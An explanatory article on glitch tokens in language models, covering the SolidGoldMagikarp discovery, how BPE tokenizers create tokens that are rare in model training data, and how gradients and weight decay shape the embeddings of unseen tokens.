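# Glitch tokens and undertrained vocabulary: how they differ from non-robust features

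## What is a glitch token?

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary on which the model behaves abnormally. Language models read text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are numbered units of text, often a word or part of a word. A model that handles most of its tokens well may still fail at simple tasks with others, such as repeating them back. The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token). When people asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to repeat that string in early 2023, it replied with "distribute".

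### The discovery

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described glitch tokens in February 2023 in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They found them by accident while building a tool that searches for prompts that make a model produce a chosen continuation. The search relied on the model's token embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, learned in training, that gives a token's position in a space of many dimensions (768 in the smallest GPT-2). Tokens with related meanings tend to lie near one another.

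Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by running k-means clustering on the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two openly available models that share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. K-means sorts points into a fixed number of groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Many of the resulting groups contained related words. But when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to each centre, they kept getting the same few odd tokens, such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp", "cloneembedreportprint" and some control characters. Most of these tokens had been assigned to other groups, whose centres were closer still.

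Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that the odd tokens had the shortest vectors. They then found that many of them lay close to the average position of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, the typical token is about 1.00 away from that point, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 away. But *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the same strings are among the tokens farthest from the average. Position in the space therefore can't define a glitch token, at least not across models.

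The strings did have a similar effect on models. A web search turned up little about them, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT, which could not even repeat them. They then tried twelve wordings of a request to repeat each string on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, but GPT-3 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2, and it also had trouble with the strings.

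### The symptoms

Some replies replaced the string with another. ChatGPT returned " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception". Davinci-instruct-beta often produced " newcom", an otherwise unremarkable token that Rumbelow and Watkins estimate appeared in about 15% of many thousands of completions. Other replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." A few were insults, such as "You're a jerk" in response to a request to repeat "StreamerBot".

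Output also varied when it should have been fixed. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time. But with " guiActiveUn" in the prompt, davinci-instruct-beta at temperature zero answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal scores and that tiny rounding errors tipped the choice, but they did not test this.

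GPT-2 and GPT-J mostly gave blander evasions to the prompts that had produced insults, though GPT2-xl occasionally produced an outburst. This suggests that the tone of a reply depends more on the model than on the token.

Rumbelow and Watkins had davinci-instruct-beta repeat all 50,257 tokens, set aside those it repeated correctly, and gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of fifty. This left 374 tokens, of which they judged 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly word endings, such as "ysics" and "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics" and "website". It could produce these tokens inside the longer word but tended not to produce them alone. Sorting tokens into the two groups was a judgement call, and Rumbelow and Watkins say the category isn't clearly defined.

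Rumbelow and Watkins's most informative test used the open models, which were not trained to follow instructions. Each prompt showed three strings copied correctly and then gave a fourth to copy. They ran the test on 85 of the strange tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Strange tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
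|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string, although it had presumably never seen most of them either, so an unfamiliar sequence of letters is not the problem. The likely difference is that the tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several short, common tokens, which the model can copy one after another, but keeps " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token.

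### How a model reads and writes tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Developers build it before they train the model, often on different data. The usual method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts from single bytes or characters. It finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. From a text full of "low", "lower" and "lowest", it might first merge "l" and "o" into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low". The finished tokenizer applies the same merges to new text, in the same order of priority. Any string that was frequent enough in the tokenizer's own data can become a single token, however odd it looks. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, includes " SolidGoldMagikarp" (token 43,453) as well as ordinary words like " duck" (token 22,045).

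The model receives only that number, which it uses to look up a row in a table. The row is the token's input embedding, the vector that represents the token as it enters the network. The number doesn't record how the token is spelled, so a model that can spell " duck" has learned the spelling from its training text.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which removing one space changes the model's answer. Given "fort awesome", which reaches it as ordinary tokens, the model correctly describes an icon library. Given "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, it describes a game about building forts. The two strings look like the same name to a person, but the model receives different numbers for them and so looks up different vectors.

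Writing works in the other direction. The layers of the network turn the vectors of the whole prompt into one final vector, *h*, at the place where the next token will go. Every token *i* in the vocabulary also has an output embedding *u<sub>i</sub>*, and its score is the dot product of *u<sub>i</sub>* and *h*, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

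$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot h}}$$

After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives " Paris" a high probability and " duck" a tiny one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Some models, such as GPT-2, have tied embeddings, meaning that each token's input and output embeddings are the same vector. GPT-J uses separate vectors.

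To repeat a token, a model needs an input embedding that lets its later layers identify the token in the prompt, and an output embedding that gives the token a high score when it should come next. A fault in either embedding is enough to prevent the repetition.

Training sets the values of both vectors through a very large number of small corrections. The training program has the model predict each next token in a stretch of real text, then computes the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If " Paris" got 0.60, the loss is 0.51. The program then calculates the slope of the loss for every weight (the weights are the model's adjustable numbers, including the embeddings) and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Next time, " Paris" might get 0.61, for a loss of 0.49.

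With untied embeddings, a training step corrects a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in the text being processed. For example, the vector for " duck" is corrected when the text contains " duck". If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding gets no such corrections and never comes to represent anything.

### Behaviour and cause

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected from the start that these tokens had rarely appeared in the models' training data. The strings look like usernames, online-shop code and game logs, which may have been included in the tokenizer's training data but left out of the model's.

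Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call a token "under-trained" if it occurred rarely or never in the model's training data, which is the suspected cause of glitch behaviour. They reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear evidence that they never occurred. Both terms describe a token's training history, whereas "glitch token" is the natural term for a token that a model fails to repeat, spell or otherwise handle. One can test for this behaviour without knowing the token's history, and can check the history from the training data without running the model.

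The literature often treats undertrained tokens and tokens that cause errors as the same thing. Even Land and Bartolo, in their abstract, describe "glitch tokens" as vocabulary entries that are nearly or entirely absent from training. *GlitchMiner* (2024) combines erroneous output, unusual embeddings and scarcity in the training data in one description. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from seven language models and three commercial counterparts, then built a detector that looks for clusters among the embeddings, which assumes that misbehaviour is related to a token's position in embedding space. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenizers, identifies potential "glitch" tokens by how close their vectors are to those of dummy entries that never occurred in training. That is a reasonable test for undertraining, but it doesn't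 show whether any of the tokens would cause errors. The word "glitch" is also used more broadly, for cases like *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, where the trigger is an ordinary phrase rather than a rare token.

The number of glitch tokens found depends on the definition. Tang and colleagues use a purely behavioural test, classing a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it exactly, spell it, or count its characters. By that test, glitch tokens make up 12% to 20% of the vocabulary in each of ten models. Land and Bartolo, who look for severe undertraining, typically find 0.1% to 1%. The two studies tested different models, but the definitions must account for much of a gap this wide. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B alone, Tang and colleagues' total rises from 11,733 tokens that fail repetition to 16,579 that fail repetition or spelling, and to 22,026 with character counting included.

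The 22,026 tokens were not necessarily all rare in training, because a word can appear often without the model learning how many letters it has. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures belong to particular tokens and are not just a general weakness at counting. That seems right, though it does not show that those tokens were rare. Even the repetition figure may be too high, since the test requires an exact match, and Land and Bartolo note that models commonly return an equivalent token without its leading space.

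Two further cases show that a token's behaviour can't be explained by its training history alone. Llama-3.1-70B has 15,878 glitch tokens, about six thousand fewer than the smaller model in its family, which has the same vocabulary, so whether a token glitches also depends on the model. In AI21's Jamba model, Land and Bartolo found a start-of-text control marker whose embedding shows that it clearly occurred in training, yet the model's highest probability of producing it was around one in a hundred million. A model has no occasion to learn to produce a marker that only ever appears in the input, so this marker fails the output test completely without being undertrained in the ordinary sense.

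" SolidGoldMagikarp" is both a glitch token and an undertrained token in GPT-J. The model can hardly be made to output it, and Land and Bartolo confirm that it is undertrained. It is not among the tokens they could confirm as undertrained in GPT-2, which has the same vocabulary. Whether a token is a glitch token therefore depends on the model and the test, and whether it is undertrained depends on the training data.

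### A possible relative

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens while building a generator of adversarial inputs, and the tokens clearly resemble adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model makes an error a person would not. For example, an image classifier may put a photograph in the wrong category after changes too faint to see. One leading account attributes such errors to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the right answer but that people neither perceive nor use. On this account, the model has learned real patterns in its data, and the alteration disrupts them.

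A person can read "SolidGoldMagikarp" aloud and copy it out without effort, and GPT-3 could not. Do glitch tokens have the same cause?

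## How does a token enter the vocabulary and then go missing from training?

A tokenizer and the model that uses it learn from separate bodies of text, and the usual procedure doesn't ensure that the two match. If developers omit the pages where a string was common from the model's training data, the string's token stays in the vocabulary, but the model has no examples from which to learn it.

### A worked example

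Suppose a tokenizer's text contains only five different words. "cat" appears 15 times, "hat" 9 times and "six" 4 times, all on ordinary pages. The username "catqix" appears 10 times and its short form "qix" twice, all on one forum page.

The most frequent neighbouring pair is "a" and "t", with 34 occurrences (15 in "cat", 9 in "hat" and 10 in "catqix"), so BPE merges these first. The most frequent pair is then "c" and "at", with 25 occurrences, so "cat" becomes a token too. The table shows six rounds of this process. Its last two columns show how often each token appears when the finished tokenizer splits the text, with and without the forum page.

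| Round | Pair merged | Count of the pair | New token | Uses with the forum page | Uses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 34 | at | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | c + at | 25 | cat | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | i + x | 16 | ix | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | q + ix | 12 | qix | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | cat + qix | 10 | catqix | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | h + at | 9 | hat | 9 | 9 |

The username "catqix" occurs 10 times and "hat" only 9, so the username gets its token first. BPE doesn't check whether a string is a word or how many pages it comes from. If the vocabulary had room for only five merges, it would include "catqix" and leave "hat" in two pieces.

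If the developers now filter out the forum page, "catqix" and "qix" drop to zero, although both stay in the vocabulary.

The token "at" has a count of zero even with the forum page included. BPE keeps a token in the vocabulary after merging it into a longer one, and here every "at" ends up inside "cat" or "hat". Such a leftover token is called a fragment. It can be missing from training even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text.

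The counts also suggest a way to spot fragments. "qix" occurred 12 times when BPE created it, and "catqix" then absorbed 10 of those occurrences, leaving 2. BPE always merges the most frequent pair, so it numbers its tokens in order of falling counts. If a fragment and the longer token containing it have neighbouring numbers, their counts were almost equal, so the fragment hardly ever occurred on its own.

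### Usernames, game logs and shop code

GPT-2's vocabulary contains many such neighbours. A forum post from September 2024, *A new class of glitch tokens*, cites " TheNitrome" (token 42,089) and " TheNitromeFan" (token 42,090). Rumbelow and Watkins list fourteen families of strange tokens in which shorter tokens are nested inside longer ones. In one family, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" contains "InstoreAndOnline", which contains "oreAndOnline", which contains "oreAnd". There is a slightly larger gap in the token numbers after "oreAnd", which is also used in the names of programming functions such as "_IgnoreAndReturn()".

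Ordinary English words leave fragments in the vocabulary too. Token 17,629 is " practition", but " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, so the shorter one is almost never used. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports only 13 examples of it in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, mostly in misspellings, words broken across lines and rare forms such as "practitioning".

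Some of the odder strings come from Reddit, video games and online shops. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" were the usernames of posters in r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. " attRot" is a variable in the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program. A companion post, *Glitch token catalog*, traces "UCHIJ" to Minecraft crash logs and "cffff" to the colour codes in World of Warcraft chat. "quickShip" (39,752), "isSpecialOrderable" (39,755) and "inventoryQuantity" (39,756) come from the code behind a web shop's product pages. Their token numbers are nearly consecutive, as one would expect of strings that each appear once in every copy of the same page template.

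"GoldMagikarp" is token 42,202, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes 1,251 places later. The leading space may be the reason. Reddit often writes the name as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", with no space before "Solid", and those occurrences would add to the count for "GoldMagikarp" but not to the count for the full token. *A new class of glitch tokens* suggests that the tokenizer processed more of the user's posts later on, but this is less likely because BPE counts pairs over the whole text at once, regardless of order.

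Some of the longest tokens come from garbled text. When software repeatedly misreads a character's encoding and saves the result, a page can fill with "ÃÂÃÂÃÂ". GPT-2 has tokens for several lengths of this sequence, up to 64 characters. BPE reaches that length in few merges, because merging a token with a copy of itself doubles its length. *Glitch token catalog* counts 9,468 copies of the longest one in OpenWebText, all from archive.org, so text from that one site probably put it in the vocabulary.

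The same post gives some idea of how rare these strings were in the model's own data. OpenWebText consists of 20,610 archive files, each holding many pages. "EStreamFrame", "assetsadobe" and "?????-?????-" occur in none of them, while "catentry" occurs in four and "UCHIJ" in five. The token "@#&" occurs in 25 files. In 24 of them it appears one to four times each, in censored swear words, and in the other it appears 3,299 times, in a script for a Minecraft add-on.

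OpenWebText is a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so a string with a count of zero there may still have appeared in the real data. The count is even weaker evidence about GPT-3, whose developers used a different mix of text. A low count also does not show that anyone removed the string. *A new class of glitch tokens* expresses doubt that OpenAI excluded most of these strings, but leaves the argument for a later post. For the fragments, at least, exclusion is not needed to explain the low counts.

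### When one document makes a token

GPT-2's developers never released the text used to train its tokenizer, so the origins above rest on web searches and a reconstruction. Token origins can be checked directly for StarCoder2, a family of code models, because BigCode, the open scientific collaboration behind it, published the tokenizer's training data. Land and Bartolo traced some of StarCoder2's undertrained tokens and found that several each came from a single document.

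One document, which repeats the misspelt mock Latin "Loremipumdolorsitamet" and so on to show how long a Java variable name can be, produced several very long tokens. One of these begins "ittrLoremipum", which joins the end of one copy to the start of the next, so the copies must have had no break between them. A file of Wordle solutions, sorted by dialect, produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German. A document full of encoded data produced "BjKPZFq".

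A string of this kind can end up undertrained even if its document stays in the model's data, because it occurs nowhere else. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count. In the worked example, which has room for only five merges, counting each pair at most five times per document would have put "hat" in the vocabulary instead of "catqix".

### Tokens that text cannot produce

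Some tokens are missing from training for reasons unrelated to frequency. Many tokenizers work on bytes, the 256 values computers use to store text, so that they can represent any input. UTF-8, the standard way to write characters as bytes, uses only 243 of these values, so a tokenizer with a token for every byte has 13 tokens that never occur in valid text. Some tokenizers, including those of Llama 2 and Mistral, also have byte tokens for ordinary letters that already have character tokens. The tokenizer always uses the character token, so the byte token goes unused.

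Land and Bartolo find a similar problem in GPT-2, where all control characters (invisible codes such as the tab) except the line break appear untrained. They suspect that text went through different clean-up steps in training and in use. If so, a user who pastes in a table with tabs may be giving GPT-2 a token that its training text never contained.

Developers also reserve tokens so that they can use them later without changing the tokenizer. AI21's Jamba has 1,542 untrained special tokens, and GPT-J has 143 dummy tokens that only round its vocabulary up to 50,400. However, Land and Bartolo found that some special tokens they expected to be untrained had clearly appeared in training, probably because programming guides mention them in plain text and the tokenizer converts that text into the actual special tokens.

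Other tokens are unreachable, meaning that the tokenizer never produces them from text. Land and Bartolo checked for this by converting each token to its string, tokenizing the string and seeing whether the same token came back. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the developers had added by hand fail this check, and their embeddings look completely untrained. Stability AI's StableLM2 reuses an existing vocabulary with tokens for multi-digit numbers, but its developers set the tokenizer to split numbers into single digits, which made those tokens unreachable.

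A token can be unreachable and still be trained, as happened in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its tokenizer has over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, yet many of them occurred in the training data. Land and Bartolo trace this partly to a change in the software library that runs the tokenizer. The older version presumably still produced these tokens when the developers prepared the training text.

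Processing mistakes can also put strings that no one wrote into the tokenizer's training text. The vocabulary of Yi 9B, a model for English and Chinese, includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programs often write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", and these tokens seem to have lost the backslash. Once the developers fix such an error, the model's training data will rarely contain the string.

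### Inherited vocabularies and Chinese advertisements

Building a tokenizer takes effort, so developers often reuse someone else's. Other companies' models have inherited many undertrained tokens from OpenAI's cl100k, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Part of the cause is how cl100k splits text. Every BPE tokenizer of this type first splits text into chunks, roughly one per word, and then merges only within a chunk. In cl100k a chunk may begin with a tab or a punctuation mark, so "$PostalCodesNL" became one token. Small changes in what comes before the name can produce different tokens, which makes an already rare string even rarer.

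Alibaba's Qwen models extend cl100k from about 100,000 tokens to more than 150,000. The additions include archaic Chinese characters, as well as Korean characters that are correctly formed but never appear in normal text. Qwen1.5 32B has 2,450 confirmed undertrained tokens, one of the highest totals in Land and Bartolo's survey. Meta's Llama 3 also builds on cl100k and shares many of the same tokens. Its 28,000 additions include new ones such as "krvldkf".

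OpenAI replaced cl100k with a larger vocabulary, o200k, for GPT-4o. It too has undertrained tokens, and Land and Bartolo note that several apparently come from Chinese advertisements. One is " 天天中彩票APP", roughly "win the lottery every day app". Such spam repeats the same phrases over thousands of pages, and developers usually try to filter it out before training a model. The phrases would then have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model, as with the usernames but on a larger scale. OpenAI has published neither text, so this explanation is inferred from the strings themselves.

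### Same vocabulary, different data

These origins all fit a mismatch between the two bodies of text, but they don't show how much the mismatch matters. A better test keeps the vocabulary the same and changes the model's training data. Land and Bartolo's survey allows this comparison because it includes several models that share a tokenizer. For each model, they tested the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked most suspicious. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it less than a 1% probability in prompts designed to make the model repeat it.

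| Tokenizer | Model | Parameters | Embeddings | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 20 billion | untied | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 6.7 billion | untied | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 7 billion | untied | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | tied | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | tied | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | untied | 103 of 999 |
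| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 6 billion | untied | 200 of 999 |

The GPT-NeoX tokenizer gives a cleaner comparison. Its developers built it from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and then trained GPT-NeoX 20B on the same collection. That model has 10 confirmed undertrained tokens. OLMo's developers reused the tokenizer but trained on other text, and their model has 178. Model size does not explain the difference, because Pythia, which was also trained on the Pile, is slightly smaller than OLMo and has only 14. The tokens themselves also suggest that the training data is responsible. One of those confirmed in OLMo is "medscimonit", apparently from the web address of the journal *Medical Science Monitor*. A string like this can appear often in one collection and be missing from another.

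The models also differ in how they apply weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply it only to the weights in use at that step, whereas OLMo v1.7 also applies it to the embeddings of tokens that do not occur, and these shrink almost to nothing. Land and Bartolo think such choices probably affect how severe undertraining becomes, but they know of no systematic test in recent language models. The change in the tokenizer library may also have altered which tokens OLMo saw. Land and Bartolo say the match between tokenizer and model data is likely "in part" why GPT-NeoX 20B does so well. Still, a gap of more than twelvefold between two models of nearly the same size would be hard to explain without the data.

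The comparison between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is weaker. GPT-J has three times as many confirmed tokens, which Land and Bartolo attribute to training data that differs more from the tokenizer's. But GPT-J is also four times as large, and its embeddings are untied, while GPT-2 XL's are tied. Because of this difference in embeddings, Land and Bartolo selected candidates by the length of the input embedding in GPT-J and by similarity to known unused tokens in GPT-2 XL.

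The number of confirmed undertrained tokens can vary widely within a model family, even when the tokenizer is the same. Google's Gemma 2B has 3,161 out of 5,117 tested, while Gemma 7B has 800. Cohere's Command R has 306 out of 5,012, while the larger Command R+ has 75. In Llama 2, the larger model has more, with 32 out of 639 compared with 20 for the smaller one. The threefold difference between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are much less alike, therefore can't be attributed to training data alone, although it is in the direction that a mismatch between tokenizer and training data predicts.

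### The case of " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2

Rumbelow and Watkins listed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as an anomalous token in the vocabulary that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J share. Land and Bartolo later confirmed it as undertrained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Both results can be right, because the two studies used different criteria and partly different models.

Rumbelow and Watkins based their list mainly on failures in ChatGPT and GPT-3, so a token could qualify without failing in GPT-2. The lists of extreme embeddings they print for each model also differ. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the roughly twenty tokens closest to the average in GPT-J but is missing from the equally short lists for GPT2-small and GPT2-xl. " RandomRedditor" is on the list of tokens farthest from the average in GPT2-xl, and Land and Bartolo did confirm that token in the same model.

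The repetition tests also differ in difficulty. In Rumbelow and Watkins's copying test on the open models, the strange token appeared only once. One of Land and Bartolo's prompts contains 19 completed examples of copying the token being tested, and they keep the highest probability from three such prompts. A model with only a vague representation of a token could fail to copy it after one appearance but succeed after 19 examples. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that tokens which pass their strict test can still cause errors elsewhere.

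"Fishing for Magikarp" does not report whether " SolidGoldMagikarp" passed the prompt tests in GPT-2 or was never tested because its embedding was not among the most suspicious 2%. In either case, GPT-2 seems to have learned more about the token than GPT-J did, perhaps because GPT-2's training text was closer to the text used to build the tokenizer and mentioned the name a little more often.

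## What does training do to a token it never sees?

A token that never occurs in the training text still has an input embedding and an output embedding, and both start as random numbers. If the two are separate vectors, training either leaves the input embedding unchanged or shrinks it towards zero. The output embedding changes at every step, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary each time it makes a prediction.

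### The input embedding

When a token is absent from a training step, changing its input embedding would not change any prediction in that step. The slope of the loss with respect to that embedding is therefore exactly zero, so the embedding gets no correction. If the token is absent from every step, its embedding keeps its random starting values.

Weight decay changes this. At each step it multiplies a weight by a number slightly below one, which depends on the learning rate *η* (the setting that scales every correction) and the decay strength *λ*. For an input embedding *v* that gets no other correction, the update is

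$$v \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,v$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector by 0.99997, which halves its length about every 23,000 steps. About 5% of the starting length is left after 100,000 steps, and about one ten-trillionth after a million. Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the vector still points in its original random direction.

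The example assumes a constant learning rate, but developers usually raise the rate at the start of a run and lower it later, so the shrinkage depends on the sum of the rates over all steps. The example also assumes that weight decay applies to the embeddings of absent tokens, which is not true of every model.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the decay formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with public training text. The input embeddings of 251 tokens had almost vanished. None of these tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, while every token that did occur had an embedding with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is less than a hundredth of a percent of what the model processed in training, so the 251 tokens may have occurred elsewhere in the text.

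The vectors' lengths are better evidence. For 250 of the tokens, the lengths are between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, about what the formula gives for a vector that decayed through the whole run and received no other correction. A single occurrence after the very start of training would have moved a vector's length far outside that range. The remaining vector is about 190,000 times as long, perhaps because its token occurred at some point well before the end.

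Developers disagree about whether to apply weight decay to embeddings. *OLMoE* (2024) notes that embeddings are commonly excluded, but reports that decaying them improved performance only slightly, so the developers applied decay to everything. Land and Bartolo report that OLMo v1.7 also decays all its embeddings, and they describe two other arrangements. The table shows what the vectors of unseen tokens look like in each case.

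| Model | Input embeddings that decay | Vectors of unseen tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B, Pythia 6.7B | only those in use at that step | short, but not near zero |
| OLMo v1 | none | not near zero |
| OLMo v1.7 | all | near zero |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | all | about 3.4 trillionths long |

In both GPT-NeoX and OLMo v1, an unseen token gets no correction and no decay, so its vector should keep its initial value. Land and Bartolo could identify undertrained tokens in GPT-NeoX by their short input embeddings, but for OLMo v1 they needed a method based on output embeddings. Length can reveal unseen tokens only if training gives the other tokens' embeddings clearly different lengths, and input embeddings can be slow to change.

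*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training changed the embeddings of a later OLMo model with one billion parameters and untied embeddings. After 20 billion tokens of training, most input embeddings still had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting lengths. After about 40 billion tokens, the average cosine similarity between an embedding and its starting value was 0.87 for input embeddings and 0.56 for output embeddings, where 1 means the direction is unchanged.

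### The output embedding

The loss depends on every output embedding, whether or not the token occurs. If *t* is the token that actually comes next, the formula for the probabilities gives

$$L = -\log p_t = -u_t \cdot h + \log \sum_j e^{u_j \cdot h}$$

The first term contains only the correct token's vector and contributes −*h* to its slope. The second term contains every token's vector and contributes *p<sub>i</sub>h* to the slope for token *i*. Together they give

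$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \begin{cases} (p_i - 1)\,h & \text{if } i = t \\ p_i\,h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves each vector against its slope, so the correct token's vector moves towards *h* and every other vector moves away from *h* in proportion to the probability the model gave its token. An unseen token is never the correct one, so every step pushes its vector away from the current *h*.

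The table below shows one such step for a vocabulary of three tokens, after "The capital of France is". The unseen token's probability is far higher than is realistic, to make the sums easier to follow. The moves are in multiples of *ηh*, so a positive number means a move towards *h*.

| Token | Probability | Move under plain gradient descent | Move with the unseen token's step enlarged fourfold |
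|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" (correct) | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| " Lyon" | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0 | −0.30 |

The moves in the third column always cancel out because the probabilities add up to one. Plain gradient descent can therefore move individual tokens but not the average of the vocabulary. The last column approximates Adam, the usual training method for language models. Adam divides each weight's correction by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. A rare token's slopes are usually small, so Adam enlarges its steps, and the moves no longer cancel.

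### Why unseen tokens end up together

At each step, all the unseen tokens move away from the same *h*. They differ only in how far they move, which depends on their probabilities, and these are all tiny. Over a long run they therefore follow almost the same path. In practice the final vectors *h* have a direction in common, so the pushes don't largely cancel, and the unseen tokens drift the opposite way. Weight decay, where it applies, also shrinks the random differences they started with.

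Biś and colleagues (2021) derived this gradient in *Too Much in Common*, a study of how embeddings shift during training. Researchers call the shared push the "common enemy effect" and have used it to explain why a model's embeddings as a whole tend to sit to one side of zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, argue that this explanation is incomplete because the pushes on the whole vocabulary add up to zero. They attribute the collective shift to Adam's separate scaling of each token.

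Their experiment supports their claim. They trained GPT-2-style models of three sizes on three amounts of data, once with ordinary Adam and once with a version that uses the same divisor for every token's embedding. With ordinary Adam, the average of all the embeddings was 63% to 82% as long as a typical embedding. With the modified version, it was 1% to 3% as long.

Adding the same vector to every output embedding shifts all scores equally and leaves the model's predicted probabilities unchanged. An unseen token is therefore unlikely because of where its embedding lies relative to those of the other tokens.

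Adam also makes the push last longer. Under plain gradient descent, an unseen token's vector hardly moves once its probability has fallen to one in a billion. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which shrinks along with the gradient, so the steps stay much larger until the gradient is so small that a fixed constant in the divisor dominates.

The gradient formula is exact, but the common direction of unseen tokens is partly deduced. Land and Bartolo's working hypothesis is that this direction acts as a learned constant, which lets the model give very low scores to tokens that are never correct. Their measurements in OLMo v1.7 support this, since the closer a token's output embedding is in direction to those of known unused tokens, the less often the token occurred in training. Vector length and direction are therefore useful for detecting undertrained tokens.

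When the input and output embeddings are untied, the same token can have a near-zero input embedding and an ordinary output embedding. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with input embeddings shorter than one millionth, all of which the tokenizer can produce from text. For 92% of them, the output embedding was at least 0.3 times as long as the median for the vocabulary.

### Tied embeddings

In a model with tied embeddings, each token has one vector for both input and output, and training updates it from both sides. A token that never appears in training gets no updates from the input side, but those from the output side continue and keep its vector from decaying to zero.

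Liu and colleagues looked for such vanished vectors in 291 openly available model repositories, counting only tokens that the tokenizer can produce from text. They found none in the 101 repositories with tied embeddings, but 67 of the 190 with untied embeddings had at least one. Tied models can still have many undertrained tokens. Gemma 2B, which has tied embeddings, has more confirmed cases than any other model in Land and Bartolo's survey.

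Even for ordinary tokens, the output side has more influence on a tied vector. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied OLMo model with an untied one of the same size. After a linear transformation to align the two models' embeddings, the tied vectors had an average similarity of 0.72 to the untied output embeddings and 0.53 to the untied input embeddings. In the first 1,000 steps of another training run, about 70% of the correction signal came from the output side. Multiplying the input side's signal by five reduced the vectors' similarity to the output embeddings, as expected, but only slightly, from 0.384 to 0.369.

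An unseen token gets its training signal only from the output side. When a user types the token into a tied model, the first layer receives a vector that training has shaped only to make the token improbable as output. This follows from the input and output gradients, but Lopardo and colleagues did not test it on unseen tokens.

### The strange tokens of 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins found that the strange tokens were near the centre of the embedding cloud in some models and at its edge in another. The table gives the tokens' distances from the average of all embeddings.

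| Model | Embeddings | Strange tokens | Typical token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | untied | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| GPT2-small | tied | 1.53 | 3.39 |
| GPT2-xl | tied | 3.33 | 1.84 |

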